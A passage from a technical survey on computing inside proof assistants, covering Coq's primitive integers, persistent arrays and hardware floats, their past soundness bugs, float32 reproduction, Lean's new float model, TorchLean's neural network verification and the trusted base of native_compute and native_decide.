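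Reading c takes constant time. To read position 0 of a, the program must follow two notes before it reaches the storage. In the 2010 implementation, reading a version that is k updates old can take k steps. The *Primitive objects* page of the Coq manual gives a worst case proportional to the array's length, for a version that differs in every cell from the one with fast access. According to the same page, the version with fast access changes dynamically, so a program that alternates between two very different versions can hit this worst case repeatedly.

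Weights do not change during a forward pass, so reading them is always fast. Training would replace them constantly, but the notes point from old versions to new ones, so the garbage collector can delete the notes once nothing uses the old versions.

The main operations create an array, read an entry, write an entry and return the length. Each array also has a default value, which is returned when a read is out of bounds, so reads don't need a proof that the index is valid. In the 2010 version, the logic defined an array as a list, and only the virtual machine stored it as an actual array. The Rocq Prover manual now introduces the array type as an axiom. Further axioms state that a write sets the chosen entry to the new value and leaves the others unchanged.

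### Checking SAT proofs

Armand and colleagues tested integers and arrays together on proofs from a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be true. When a formula can't be true, the solver zChaff can output a certificate, which is a list of resolution steps. Each step derives "C or D" from "x or C" and "not x or D", and the last step derives the empty clause, a contradiction. They wrote a checker for these certificates in 363 lines of Coq, with a correctness proof of 1,621 lines. The checker stores literals as machine integers and clauses in an array.

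The table gives times in seconds on a 2.33 GHz Xeon with 3 GB of memory. The Coq total also includes parsing. The Isabelle column is for an earlier tool that replayed each proof through inferences.

| Problem | Clauses | zChaff finds proof | Isabelle | Coq total | Type-checking the certificate | Running the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barrel7 | 13,765 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
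| 6pipe | 394,739 | 42.2 | out of memory | 24.7 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| longmult14 | 22,390 | 408.6 | out of memory | 73.6 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| hole12 | 949 | 144.5 | 61.1 | 58.3 | 18.5 | 37.4 |
| hole13 | 1,197 | 5,048.2 | out of memory | 1,068.3 | 387.4 | 592.7 |

Checking the proof in Coq took less time than finding it on eight of the nine problems tested, but about ten times as long as with zChaff's own C checker. On the 6pipe problem, Coq spent more time type-checking the certificate than checking the proof. Network weights also enter Coq as a large term, so type-checking them could take longer than running a single forward pass. Primitive integers should reduce the type-checking time, since Coq can now store them compactly in terms.

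Another example from Armand and colleagues separates the effect of arrays from that of machine integers, which these tests do not. They explored all 3,674,160 positions of the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube to prove that it can always be solved in 11 moves. An earlier version of the proof, with machine integers but no arrays, took 4 minutes. The version that packs the positions as bits into an array of 118,522 integers took 10 seconds.

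### Hardware floats

*Primitive Floats in Coq* (Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2019) added a type `float` for binary64, the 64-bit format with 53 significant bits. Its 15 operations include addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and comparison. Others split a float into a significand and an exponent, or return the next larger or smaller float.

The specification describes a float as a sign, an integer significand and an exponent, or as a zero, an infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). To multiply two ordinary floats, it does the following:

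1. Multiply the significands and add the exponents.
2. Shift the product right until it fits into 53 bits, recording the first discarded bit and whether any other discarded bit was 1.
3. Use this record to round to the nearest value, with ties going to the even significand.
4. Return infinity if the exponent is too large.

For each operation, one axiom states that the hardware result matches the specification. Three more axioms connect hardware floats with their descriptions. The specification comes largely from Flocq, a Coq library about floating-point arithmetic. Flocq proves that the specified multiplication correctly rounds the real product unless the result overflows. The library has grown to 66,000 lines and 2,200 theorems (Boldo, 2025, *Formal Verif. of FP Arithmetic and Maths*).

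A computation must give the same result on every processor, because two values for the same term would make a contradiction provable. Binary64 has 2⁵³ − 2 NaNs, and the hardware determines which one an operation returns, so Coq treats them all as equal. The IEEE standard treats +0 and −0 as equal, but Coq must distinguish them because 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞. Some old 32-bit processors round twice, so Bertholon and colleagues wrote the operations in C with special compiler settings, and Coq does not start if a test detects double rounding.

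Coq's primitive float operations always round to nearest, so users of interval arithmetic take the next float down or up after each operation. This makes the intervals slightly wider than necessary. In tests that Bertholon and colleagues presented in 2023, 4 of 101 proofs with the CoqInterval library failed for this reason. *Enabling Floating-Point Arithmetic in the Coq Proof Assistant* (Martin-Dorel, Melquiond and Roux, 2023) reports at least a tenfold speedup for CoqInterval and for ValidSDP, a library that proves polynomial inequalities.

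Hardware floats added 1,815 lines of OCaml and C to Coq, including 1,070 in the kernel. A proof that uses floats also depends on the C compiler and the processor. According to Rocq's documentation, `Print Assumptions` lists the primitives as axioms. A theorem that only states the result of a float computation depends on the implementation. A theorem that draws a conclusion about real numbers from that result also depends on the axioms about the operations it uses.

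### Proving that a matrix is positive definite

Bertholon and colleagues' benchmark proves that a symmetric matrix A is positive definite, meaning that xᵀAx is positive for every nonzero vector x. Cholesky decomposition looks for a matrix R with A = RᵀR, and in exact arithmetic it succeeds whenever A is positive definite. Floating-point rounding makes the equation only approximate, so the proof first subtracts a small number c from every diagonal entry:

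$$c = \frac{(n+1)\varepsilon}{1 - 2(n+1)\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{tr}(A) + 4n\big(2(n+1) + \max_i A_{ii}\big)\eta$$

Here n is the size of the matrix, tr(A) is the sum of its diagonal entries, ε is 2⁻⁵³ and η is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵. If the floating-point decomposition of the reduced matrix succeeds, A is positive definite. Roux had already proved this theorem in Coq, under mild conditions. For n = 400, c is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the trace, so the method rarely rejects a matrix whose eigenvalues are all well above zero.

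The tests used random positive definite matrices and ran on a 3.6 GHz Core i7 processor. All times are in seconds with `vm_compute`, and "emulated" means floats built from primitive integers. To time multiplication alone, Bertholon and colleagues repeated each multiplication, up to 1,000 times for hardware floats, and subtracted the original program's running time.

| Matrix size | Whole proof, emulated | Whole proof, hardware | Speedup | Multiplications, emulated | Multiplications, hardware | Speedup |
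|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.68 | 0.41 | 21 | 3.83 | 0.02 | 245 |
| 300 | 30.01 | 1.37 | 22 | 14.21 | 0.05 | 274 |
| 400 | 70.19 | 3.18 | 22 | 33.55 | 0.12 | 274 |

Under `native_compute`, which compiles to machine code, the largest proof took 13.56 seconds with emulated floats and 1.12 seconds with hardware floats. The whole proof speeds up much less than the multiplications do because the program stores its matrices as lists and spends most of the remaining time handling those lists.

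A Cholesky decomposition of size 400 takes about 10.7 million steps, each a multiplication followed by a subtraction, so `vm_compute` performed about 3.4 million steps per second, including the time spent handling lists. At that rate, the image network's forward pass would take about 0.03 seconds, and its 10,000 test images would take about five minutes. The estimate from the older CoqEAL benchmarks was three to nine hours.

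### Soundness bugs

The integers, floats and arrays have all had serious bugs. For integers, Debian's copy of the list includes wrong results for large shifts and for long multiplication on 32-bit machines. The forum post *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine* reproduces a bug in which Coq multiplied 2³² by 2³¹ and returned 2⁶⁴ instead of 2⁶³. According to the post, the bug affects the other evaluators as well as the virtual machine, so running a second evaluator would not have revealed it.

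The 2023 talk by Bertholon and colleagues describes two incorrect float specifications. The one for "less than or equal" used the name `Le` where it should have listed the results "less" and "equal". No comparison result has that name, so Coq read it as a variable that matches any result. The axiom therefore implied that 2 ≤ 1 is true, contradicting the hardware, which computed false. The other specification reversed the sign when classifying a number. Both errors came from people writing axioms by hand, and neither needed a malicious user.

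The third bug in the talk concerns arrays of floats, the type a dense layer would use. OCaml stores these arrays in a special format, and Coq's persistent arrays, which were developed partly at the same time as its floats, violated the rules of that format. According to the bug list, this could allow arbitrary code execution. Another bug made Coq compare an array's current contents when it should have compared an older version.

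Coq's developers have fixed all of these. An older bug in the virtual machine was still open in version 8.20. It is a buffer overflow that occurs only with very large closures or a very large number of arguments or nested local definitions. A network written out as thousands of nested definitions might trigger it, but a short program that reads weights from arrays should not.

### A dense layer over float arrays

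In Coq, a dense layer with ReLU takes only a few lines. The code below omits type annotations and the markers that distinguish integer from float operations.

```
Fixpoint dot k i w x acc :=
  match k with
  | O => acc
  | S k' => dot k' (i + 1) w x (acc + w.[i] * x.[i])
  end.
```

Definition relu z := if z <? 0 then 0 else z.

Fixpoint layer k j n W b x y :=
  match k with
  | O => y
  | S k' => layer k' (j + 1) n W b x
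              (y.[j <- relu (dot n 0 W.[j] x b.[j])])
  end.
```

W is an array of rows, b is the array of biases, x is the input and y is an array for the output. `dot` starts from a bias and adds n products. `layer` fills in one output at a time and always writes to the newest version of y, so each write takes constant time. The counter k is a unary natural number because Coq must check that the recursion ends, and a machine integer has no smaller part to recurse on.

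When the first layer of the two-input network receives the input (1, 1), the first neuron's running sum goes from ¼ to ¾ to −¼, so ReLU returns 0. The second neuron's sum goes from −¼ to ¾ to 5/4, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Binary64 represents all these numbers exactly, and `vm_compute` can prove that the output array contains 0 and 5/4.

The order of the test in `relu` matters if an earlier calculation produces NaN. Every comparison with NaN is false, so this version returns NaN. The alternative `if 0 <? z then z else 0` would return 0 and hide the error.

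To prove a result about the exact model, a user can add a bound on the rounding error, as in the Cholesky proof. With 784 inputs and a bias, rounding in binary64 changes a neuron's sum by at most about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the sum of the absolute values of its terms, barring underflow. This is accurate enough for most classifications, and the numbers stay 64 bits long, while exact fractions get longer from layer to layer.

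### Reproducing float32 in binary64

Most trained weights are float32 numbers. Binary64 can hold each of them exactly, but the program above rounds results to 53 bits, while the deployed network rounds them to 24. To reproduce the deployed result, a user has to round every intermediate result again to float32.

Rounding twice can differ from rounding once. If the binary64 result falls exactly halfway between two float32 numbers, the second rounding cannot take into account which side the exact result was on. For one basic operation on float32 numbers, this never changes the answer:

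- A product of two 24-bit significands has at most 48 bits, so binary64 holds it exactly.
- A sum is exact in binary64 if the exponents differ by at most 28. Otherwise the smaller number is so small that both methods return the larger one.
- A quotient or square root that is not itself a halfway point differs from every halfway point by more than one part in 2⁵². Binary64 rounding moves it by at most one part in 2⁵³, too little to reach one.

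The user must round to float32 after every operation and add the terms in the same order as the deployed program. For the earlier sum (2²⁴ + 1) + 1, keeping a running total in binary64 and rounding only at the end would give 2²⁴ + 2, while float32 gives 2²⁴.

The method also fails for fused multiply-adds, which compute ab + c with a single rounding. Take a = 1025, b = 1047553 × 2⁻⁵⁴ and c = 1. The exact result is 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻⁵⁴, just above the halfway point between 1 and the next float32 number, 1 + 2⁻²³. A fused operation returns 1 + 2⁻²³. Computing in binary64 first rounds the result to the halfway point, and rounding that to float32 then gives 1.

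Coq's float interface has no operation that rounds to float32, but a user can build one. If |x| is at least 2ᵉ and less than 2ᵉ⁺¹, the rounded value is

$$(x + M) - M, \qquad M = 1.5 \cdot 2^{\,e+29}$$

Binary64 numbers near M have the same spacing as float32 numbers near x, 2ᵉ⁻²³. Adding M therefore rounds x correctly to float32, and subtracting M adds no further error. When e is below −126, the user must use −126 instead, because float32's spacing stops shrinking there. Results of 2¹²⁸ or more must become infinite, and negative numbers that round to zero need their sign restored. Every multiply-accumulate would need two of these roundings, so the network might run several times more slowly. If a margin is large enough, a float32 rounding bound is simpler and holds for every order of addition.

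### Neural networks formalised in Coq

Most Coq work on neural networks uses real numbers instead of the kernel's primitives. Aleksandrov and Völlinger chose reals to reason about gradients. They represent a piecewise affine function as a list of pieces, each with a region, a matrix and a vector. A region is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Neighbouring regions share a border, so the user must prove that their formulas agree there. ReLU has two pieces, 0 for x ≤ 0 and x for x ≥ 0, which meet at 0.

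One verified operation combines functions side by side, which turns single ReLUs into a layer, and another composes layers. The two-input network becomes four pieces, with a₁ and a₂ as the arguments of its two ReLUs:

| a₁ | a₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | −1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | −x₁ + 2x₂ − 3/2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x₁ + x₂ − 3/2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 |

The main theorem is that the list of pieces gives the same output as the network for every input that some piece covers. A user has to prove separately that the pieces cover all the inputs of interest.

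The construction pairs every piece of one neuron with every piece of the next and keeps empty regions. A layer of n ReLUs therefore has 2ⁿ pieces, and the image network's hidden layer would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸. No evaluator could build a list that long, though the theorems about the two operations hold for any size. Aleksandrov and Völlinger describe a converter that imports networks from ONNX, a common exchange format. The converter is mostly written in Coq, and its core has a correctness proof, which Brucker and Stell's importer lacks.

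*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) studies differentiable logics, which turn a logical property, such as robustness, into a loss function that training can minimise. The paper formalises six of these logics and corrects errors in earlier published proofs.

None of these projects runs a trained network on Coq's primitive integers, floats or arrays, and neither do Komendantskaya and colleagues' perceptron, MLCert or Murray's certifier. The parts for such a run exist. Flocq connects the primitive floats to real numbers, and Murray's theorems bound the rounding error of a ReLU network, so the main thing missing is a proof that a program like `layer` satisfies the theorems' assumptions.

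## Neural networks and floating point in Lean

Coq's kernel gains speed by passing arithmetic to the processor. Lean's kernel has no machine floats or arrays, and its only fast arithmetic is on natural numbers. It has still been able to compute with float32 since August 2026, because Lean now defines the basic floating-point operations in terms of integers. In principle, a user can prove what a small ReLU network outputs in float32 by reduction alone, without trusting the processor's floating-point unit.

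### How Lean's kernel reduces a term

Lean's kernel mainly uses weak reduction, which stops at any function that has not yet received an argument. ammkrn gives the example of a function that takes x and y and returns y + x. If x is 0, weak reduction produces the function that takes y to y + 0. To go further, the kernel has to replace y with a fresh unknown and reduce the body.

When tensors are stored as index functions, the kernel cannot look up a weight at an unknown position, so it may fail to verify that two tensors are equal even if all their entries agree. A theorem about one particular output avoids this problem.

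For natural numbers, the kernel can use built-in arithmetic instead of unfolding definitions. According to a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), this covers 15 functions:

- successor, addition, subtraction, multiplication and powers
- division, remainder and greatest common divisor
- tests for "equal" and "less than or equal"
- bitwise "and", "or" and "exclusive or", and shifts in both directions

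Lean's operations on natural numbers usually rely on GMP, a library for large integers, so multiplying two 24-bit significands takes a single call. Signed integers and fixed-width words benefit too, because Lean builds them from natural numbers.

Large computations can still fail because they nest too deeply. A recursive function that adds 784 products may create 784 nested calls. The nesting limit used to depend on the size of the machine's stack, so a proof could pass on one computer and fail on another. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the kernel now uses the `maxRecDepth` setting, which users can raise and which gives the same result on every machine.

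Some functions do not unfold. An opaque function has no definition that the kernel can use. Another module may hide the bodies of its functions. Functions defined by well-founded recursion, where the user proves that some measure decreases with each call, are irreducible by default.

One workaround is to add a counter, called fuel, that falls by one on each call. The developer who suggests this in the Zulip Chat Archive doubts that it scales, because the kernel may still construct a large proof about the counter.

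Lean 4.33.0 removed one such obstacle for neural networks. `Fin.foldl` runs through the indices 0 to n − 1 and updates a running total, which is a natural way to write a dot product. Evaluating it used to get stuck, but the kernel can now use it to prove, for example, that the numbers 0 to 7 add up to 28.

### The float model in Lean 4.33.0

Before this release, `Float` (64-bit) and `Float32` were opaque types. Compiled programs could calculate with them, but Lean could prove nothing about the results without extra axioms.

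Lean's Float and Float32 types now each wrap a logical model. *Init.Data.Float.Model.Float32* defines the float32 model as a 32-bit word that allows only one bit pattern for NaN. An operation in the model unpacks its arguments into a sign, a whole-number significand and an exponent, computes and rounds the result, and packs it back into a word. Compiled programs still use the processor's floating-point instructions.

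The release notes' example is a proof by reflexivity that 0.1 + 0.2 is not 0.3 in 64-bit arithmetic. The kernel can establish this with integers:

1. The nearest float to 0.1 is 7205759403792794 × 2⁻⁵⁶, and the nearest to 0.2 is exactly twice that.
2. Their exact sum is 21617278211378382 × 2⁻⁵⁶. This significand has 55 bits, two too many.
3. Dividing it by 4 gives 5404319552844595.5, a tie, which rounds to the even number 5404319552844596. The result is 5404319552844596 × 2⁻⁵⁴.
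4. The nearest float to 0.3 is 5404319552844595 × 2⁻⁵⁴, so the two numbers differ in the last place.

In float32, the same sum does equal 0.3, because both sides round to 10066330 × 2⁻²⁵.

Lean has two kinds of equality for floats. The logical `=` compares bit patterns, while `==` follows the IEEE standard. NaN therefore equals itself under `=` but not under `==`, and positive and negative zero are equal under `==` but not under `=`. A theorem that uses `=` to state a network's output specifies every bit of that output.

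Lean's developers compared the model with native arithmetic on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a standard test suite. They also rewrote the conversion of decimals to floats, which now passes more than five million tests. The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers* states that native operations match the model as long as foreign code does not change the processor's floating-point settings.

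A proof by reduction does not depend on whether Lean's float model matches compiled arithmetic. In Coq, a mistake in a float axiom made a contradiction provable. Lean's model consists of definitions, which add no axioms, so a mistake in it would produce true theorems about the wrong arithmetic. However, `native_decide` runs compiled code, so it could then yield a contradiction.

The model covers addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, comparisons and conversions to and from integers. This is enough for ReLU networks and for the square roots and divisions in normalisation layers. The exponential is missing, so a softmax does not reduce unless the user defines an approximation. Conversion between 32-bit and 64-bit floats does not reduce either, so the built-in types cannot be used for a layer that multiplies in 32 bits and adds in 64. The model also has no fused multiply-add.

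### One float32 neuron

A neuron with two inputs takes only a few lines in Lean:

```
def relu (z : Float32) : Float32 :=
  if z < 0 then 0 else z

def neuron (w₁ w₂ b x₁ x₂ : Float32) : Float32 :=
  relu (b + w₁ * x₁ + w₂ * x₂)
```

Suppose the weights are the float32 numbers nearest to −0.1 and −0.2, the bias is the one nearest to 0.3, and both inputs are 1. The user can enter the weights as the hexadecimal words BDCCCCCD and BE4CCCCD and the bias as 3E99999A. This avoids the decimal rounding in the Isabelle importer. The kernel would calculate the output like this:

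1. Unpacking the numbers gives −13421773 × 2⁻²⁷ and −13421773 × 2⁻²⁶ for the weights, and 10066330 × 2⁻²⁵ for the bias. The input 1 is 8388608 × 2⁻²³.
2. Multiplying the first weight by 1 multiplies the significands and adds the exponents. The product has 23 zeros at the end, so rounding it to 24 bits returns the weight unchanged.
3. To add the bias, the kernel writes it as 40265320 × 2⁻²⁷. The sum is 26843547 × 2⁻²⁷, which needs 25 bits. It is a tie and rounds to 13421774 × 2⁻²⁶.
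4. The second product is −13421773 × 2⁻²⁶. Adding it leaves 1 × 2⁻²⁶.
5. The result is not negative, so ReLU returns it. Packing gives the word 32800000.

By these rules, reflexivity should prove that the neuron's output is exactly 2⁻²⁶. In exact arithmetic, the same weights give 2⁻²⁷, half as much. If the program adds the two products first and the bias last, the products sum to −0.3 in float32 and the output is 0. The kernel can prove a theorem about either order.

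The arithmetic in this proof is short, but each multiply-accumulate needs two roundings, plus packing and unpacking. Together these steps probably take dozens of operations on natural numbers, and the kernel also has to unfold the definitions around them.

### One model with several kinds of numbers

*TorchLean* is the most extensive framework for neural networks in Lean. Each tensor's type includes its shape, so Lean rejects a program that passes a 128-entry vector to a layer expecting 784 entries. Like the Isabelle package's size checks, this check doesn't catch a transposed square matrix. Broadcasting, which repeats a small tensor to match a larger one, requires an explicit operation in TorchLean, whereas PyTorch can do it silently.

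The model takes its number type as a parameter, and that type only has to provide arithmetic, comparisons, constants and functions such as the exponential. The framework can translate the model into a computation graph, in which each node has an operation, an output shape and a list of the earlier nodes that supply its inputs. For a dense layer with ReLU, the main steps are a matrix product, an addition and a ReLU. Because nodes refer only to earlier nodes, evaluating them in order always finishes.

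The same graph works for every number type, including affine bounds, which are linear functions of the inputs that lie above and below each value. For the neuron above, the value before ReLU is:

| Kind of number | Inputs | Value before ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Real | both 1 | 2⁻²⁷ |
| Float32, bias added last | both 1 | 0 |
| Interval | anywhere from 0 to 1 | from 2⁻²⁷ to about 0.3 |
| Affine | anywhere from 0 to 1 | b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no error |

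The interval bound proves that the exact output is positive, but the float32 output is 0. Both calculations share one graph, so they are guaranteed to concern the same network, but the user still needs a rounding bound to relate the exact output to the float32 output.

George and colleagues proved that, for a restricted class of programs that only compute a forward pass, the translated graph returns the same value or the same error as the program. They left a theorem for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work. They also proved that backpropagation on a graph computes the correct derivative over the real numbers, provided that each operation's derivative rule is correct and ReLU never receives exactly 0. According to the paper, this theorem did not yet cover complete GPT-style networks.

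### TorchLean's float32

The paper predates Lean 4.33.0, so TorchLean has its own float32, called IEEE32Exec. It stores each number as a 32-bit word and implements rounding, infinities, NaNs and signed zeros in ordinary Lean definitions. A second model, FP32, performs each operation on real numbers and then rounds. IEEE32Exec can run, while FP32 suits proofs about errors. A theorem connects them for the basic operations. For addition it is

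$$\mathrm{toReal}(x \oplus y) = \mathrm{round}_{32}\big(\mathrm{toReal}(x) + \mathrm{toReal}(y)\big)$$

where ⊕ is IEEE32Exec's addition and toReal gives the real number that a word represents. The theorem requires finite inputs and a finite result, and it extends to whole expressions. In step 3 of the neuron's calculation, for instance, both sides equal 13421774 × 2⁻²⁶.

IEEE32Exec also provides interval arithmetic that rounds endpoints outwards. For the sum 2²⁴ + 1, rounding both endpoints to nearest would give an interval that contains only 2²⁴, not the exact result.

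TorchLean specifies its own approximations for common functions such as exp and log. For some others, it may call native code and round the result to float32, which adds that code to the trusted base.

None of this proves that a particular processor behaves like IEEE32Exec. TorchLean lets users state that as an assumption, which then appears in any theorem about the deployed network. Users could now prove part of the connection between Lean's own `Float32` and IEEE32Exec, because `Float32` addition and multiplication have definitions to compare.

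Layer-by-layer error bounds build on the FP32 model. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* describes theorems for single layers and small networks, as well as theorems that widen a real-valued bound enough to cover float32 execution. Widening the bound this way would correct the neuron's misleading lower bound.

TorchLean has changed since the paper, and FloatLib now supplies its arithmetic, according to the project's overview, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*. FloatLib's `roundoff` tactic reads an operator's Lean code and proves a bound on its rounding error for every IEEE format. The library of proofs also includes a rounding bound for a transformer block, for which the user must supply bounds on the weights and the exact intermediate values. Such a theorem does not require a forward pass, but the bound may become too loose over many layers.

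### The GPU path

TorchLean can also send work to a GPU through Lean's foreign function interface. In the paper's version, a matrix multiplication works as follows:

1. A Lean wrapper checks the shapes, number format and device.
2. It calls a function that Lean knows only by name and type.
3. C code allocates memory on the GPU and starts a routine from Nvidia's cuBLAS library.
4. Lean receives a reference to the result.

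The kernel cannot reduce this function because it has no definition in the logic. TorchLean defines what the product should be, and an explicit assumption, supported by tests, links the GPU's result to that definition. The assumption must cover details such as the order of additions. The current version uses LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library, for standard tensor operations, with the same trust boundary.

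The paper's theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention also does not verify GPU code. FlashAttention is a faster algorithm that computes attention in blocks. In the paper's schematic listing, the formal version ignores the block sizes and calls ordinary attention, so the two are equal by definition. A proof can use the theorem to replace one operator with the other, but the theorem would still hold if the GPU routine had a bug.

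### What the kernel checks

The word "verified" can mean several things in this setting, depending on which program did the work.

| Task | What performs the calculation | What the kernel checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a float32 output by reflexivity | Lean's kernel | Every step |
| Prove a general theorem about a graph | None required | The whole proof |
| Run a certificate checker | Compiled Lean code | The checker's correctness proof, if it has one |
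| Run a model in native float32 | Compiled code and the processor | Nothing about the output |
| Run a model on a GPU | GPU libraries | Nothing about the output |

TorchLean's overview draws the same distinction for certificate checkers. A checker's report of success shows only that it accepted the certificate. A Lean theorem also requires a proof that the checker is correct and kernel-checked evidence that it accepted the certificate.

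The Python decorator `@torchlean.compile` captures a PyTorch or JAX computation as a graph and checks the graph's structure and types. PyTorch or JAX then runs the model as usual. The check does not prove that the graph matches the Python program.

### Experiments and timings

The smallest verification experiment in the TorchLean paper uses a linear classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits. It has 64 inputs and 10 outputs, so a forward pass takes 640 multiply-accumulates. The classifier got 349 of 360 test images right. For 318 images, a Lean program confirmed that changing every input by up to 0.02 could not change the answer. The program took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image.

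A harder test used 30 problems in the format of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The problems were about fully connected networks for MNIST digits. The CROWN method computes affine bounds, and α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its lower bounds for ReLU to tighten the result.

| Method | Program | Properties shown to hold | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 |
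| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 |
| α-CROWN | External, CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 |
| α-CROWN | External, A100 GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 |

The paper calls the Lean results "Lean-verified", but Lean ran these checks with native 64-bit floats instead of reducing them in the kernel. Its sketch of the interval calculation does not round the bounds outwards, so rounding could in principle make a check pass when it should narrowly fail. The results are good evidence that the shared graph works with a standard benchmark, but they are not kernel proofs about the 30 problems. The external verifier found more than twice as many results, which is why TorchLean can import bounds for Lean to check.

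Only one experiment shows how much explicit float32 arithmetic slows computation. It searches for inputs at which a neural controller breaks a stability condition, using networks of width 100, ten candidate inputs and one gradient step. PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and found nine violations. TorchLean with IEEE32Exec took about 1,212 seconds and found seven. The paper does not explain the difference in the counts. TorchLean was about 80,000 times slower, though part of the slowdown may come from its tensors and gradient code instead of the arithmetic.

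That run executed IEEE32Exec as a program. Reducing the same definitions in the kernel would probably be slower, because the kernel has to build and compare terms. The paper does not report using kernel reduction to compute a trained network's output. Lean's manual says only that Lean's own float model runs significantly slower than native code. The published timings for the official kernel, in Lean's *Checker "official"*, are for whole test files, so they do not show the time per multiply-accumulate. Some files take about 35 milliseconds and one takes 17.5 seconds.

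## Trusting compiled evaluation in Coq and Lean

Coq and Lean offer native evaluation for calculations that are too slow for reduction, as Isabelle does with `eval`. Coq runs the compiled code inside the kernel, while Lean now runs it outside the kernel and adds the answer to the logic as an axiom.

### How `native_compute` works

Coq's `native_compute` does the same job as `vm_compute`, with machine code in place of bytecode. Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire (2011) introduced the method in *Full reduction at full throttle*, and Melquiond (2026), in *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*, describes the current version. To evaluate a term such as net(1, 1), Coq takes these steps:

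1. It translates the term into an OCaml program. Functions become OCaml functions, constructors become OCaml constructors, and case distinctions become OCaml pattern matching.
2. It calls the ordinary OCaml compiler, which produces machine code, and loads this code into the running prover.
3. The processor runs the code and leaves the result in memory as an OCaml value.
4. Coq converts the value back into a term, a step called readback.
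5. The kernel compares this term with the other side of the equation.

Rocq's kernel contains both the code generator (documented in *Module Nativecode*) and the part that calls the compiler and linker (documented in *Module Nativelib*).

To read back a function, Coq applies it to a fresh unknown, as it does with `vm_compute`. In Melquiond's example, the term is a pair of 1 + 1 and the function that takes x to 0 + x. OCaml evaluates 1 + 1 to 2 and leaves the function unevaluated. Coq then applies the function to an unknown y, gets y, and reads the function back as the one that takes y to y.

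The unknowns also work as they do in `vm_compute`, except that they are OCaml functions, and a numeric tag in memory distinguishes them from ordinary functions. This design made the code 1.5 times as fast on one benchmark and 2.5 times as fast on another, compared with a preliminary version that labelled every value.

Coq can compile the definitions in a file in advance and store the machine code. It also evaluates each named constant at most once during execution. If a user defines the weights as a named constant, Coq therefore builds the arrays only once, however many inputs the network processes.

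### Speedups

Boespflug and colleagues compared three evaluators on a 64-bit computer with 4 GB of memory:

| Test | Ordinary reduction | `vm_compute` | `native_compute` | Speedup over `vm_compute` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary decision diagrams | 293 s | 22.0 s | 11.4 s | 1.9 |
| Four colour theorem | not tested | 3 h 7 min | 35 min | 5.4 |
| Lucas–Lehmer primality test | 610 s | 29.8 s | 8.5 s | 3.5 |
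| 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube | out of memory | 15.6 s | 4.5 s | 3.5 |
| Cooper's quantifier elimination | not tested | 48.2 s | 9.4 s | 5.1 |
| 2²⁷ trivial recursive calls | 147 s | 14.3 s | 1.05 s | 13.6 |

The recursive calls allocate no memory, so they show the effect of compilation most clearly. One call takes about 1.1 microseconds with ordinary reduction and 8 nanoseconds with `native_compute`. An OCaml program that Coq extracted from the same definition took 76% of the `native_compute` time. `native_compute` is slower than the extracted program mostly because it checks at each recursive call whether the argument is an unknown.

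Programs that allocate a lot of memory speed up less, because the garbage collector's work stays the same. The Cholesky proof described earlier ran 2.8 times as fast with hardware floats, and a dense layer would probably speed up by a similar factor.

Compilation also takes time. A reply in the forum thread *Using coqnative compiled files in other files* gives the hypothetical example of a fivefold speedup and a one-second start-up. With those figures, `native_compute` is faster only if `vm_compute` would take more than 1.25 seconds. It would slow down a single forward pass of the image network, which should take about 0.03 seconds with `vm_compute`. For the 10,000 test images, it would reduce the estimated time from five minutes to about one.

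### What `native_compute` adds to the trusted base

Using `native_compute` adds the whole OCaml compiler to the trusted base. Boespflug and colleagues point out that Coq already depends on this compiler, and Haftmann makes the same kind of argument for Isabelle. But years of use have tested the compiled version of Coq, whereas each call to `native_compute` compiles a new program, which could trigger a compiler bug that Coq's own code does not.

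The translation also uses OCaml functions that bypass the language's type system. Boespflug and colleagues consider this harmless because Coq has already type-checked the term. A mistake in the translation could still corrupt memory instead of causing a compilation error.

A proof by `native_compute` contains an annotation that selects the kernel's evaluator, but no extra axiom. Someone who distrusts the compiler can therefore recheck the proof with ordinary reduction. In the three tests where ordinary reduction finished, it took 26 to 140 times as long as `native_compute`.

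### How `native_decide` works

Lean's `native_decide` proves statements that a program can answer with "true" or "false". For example, a program can decide whether net(1, 1) = 3/2 by computing the output as a fraction and comparing it with 3/2. Lean's documentation of the underlying function describes most of the process:

1. Lean turns the statement into an expression e whose value is "true" or "false". The expression cannot contain free variables.
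2. It compiles e and runs it.
3. If the answer is "false", the tactic fails.
4. If the answer is "true", Lean adds an axiom stating that e equals "true".
5. A short proof derives the original statement from this axiom, and the kernel checks that proof.

With `native_decide`, the kernel doesn't check any of the network's arithmetic. `decide +kernel` instead evaluates the same kind of expression by kernel reduction, without an extra axiom. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, a discussion started by GasStationManager (2025), Lean developer Henrik Böving says that native execution can be several orders of magnitude faster.

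### From one general axiom to one per computation

Lean used to handle native evaluation inside the kernel. When the kernel reached a term of the form `reduceBool c`, it ran the compiled code for `c` and used the answer. The axiom `ofReduceBool` then stated that `c` equals this answer. Every proof by native evaluation used the same axiom, so the output of `#print axioms` showed that a theorem relied on native evaluation but not which computation it used.

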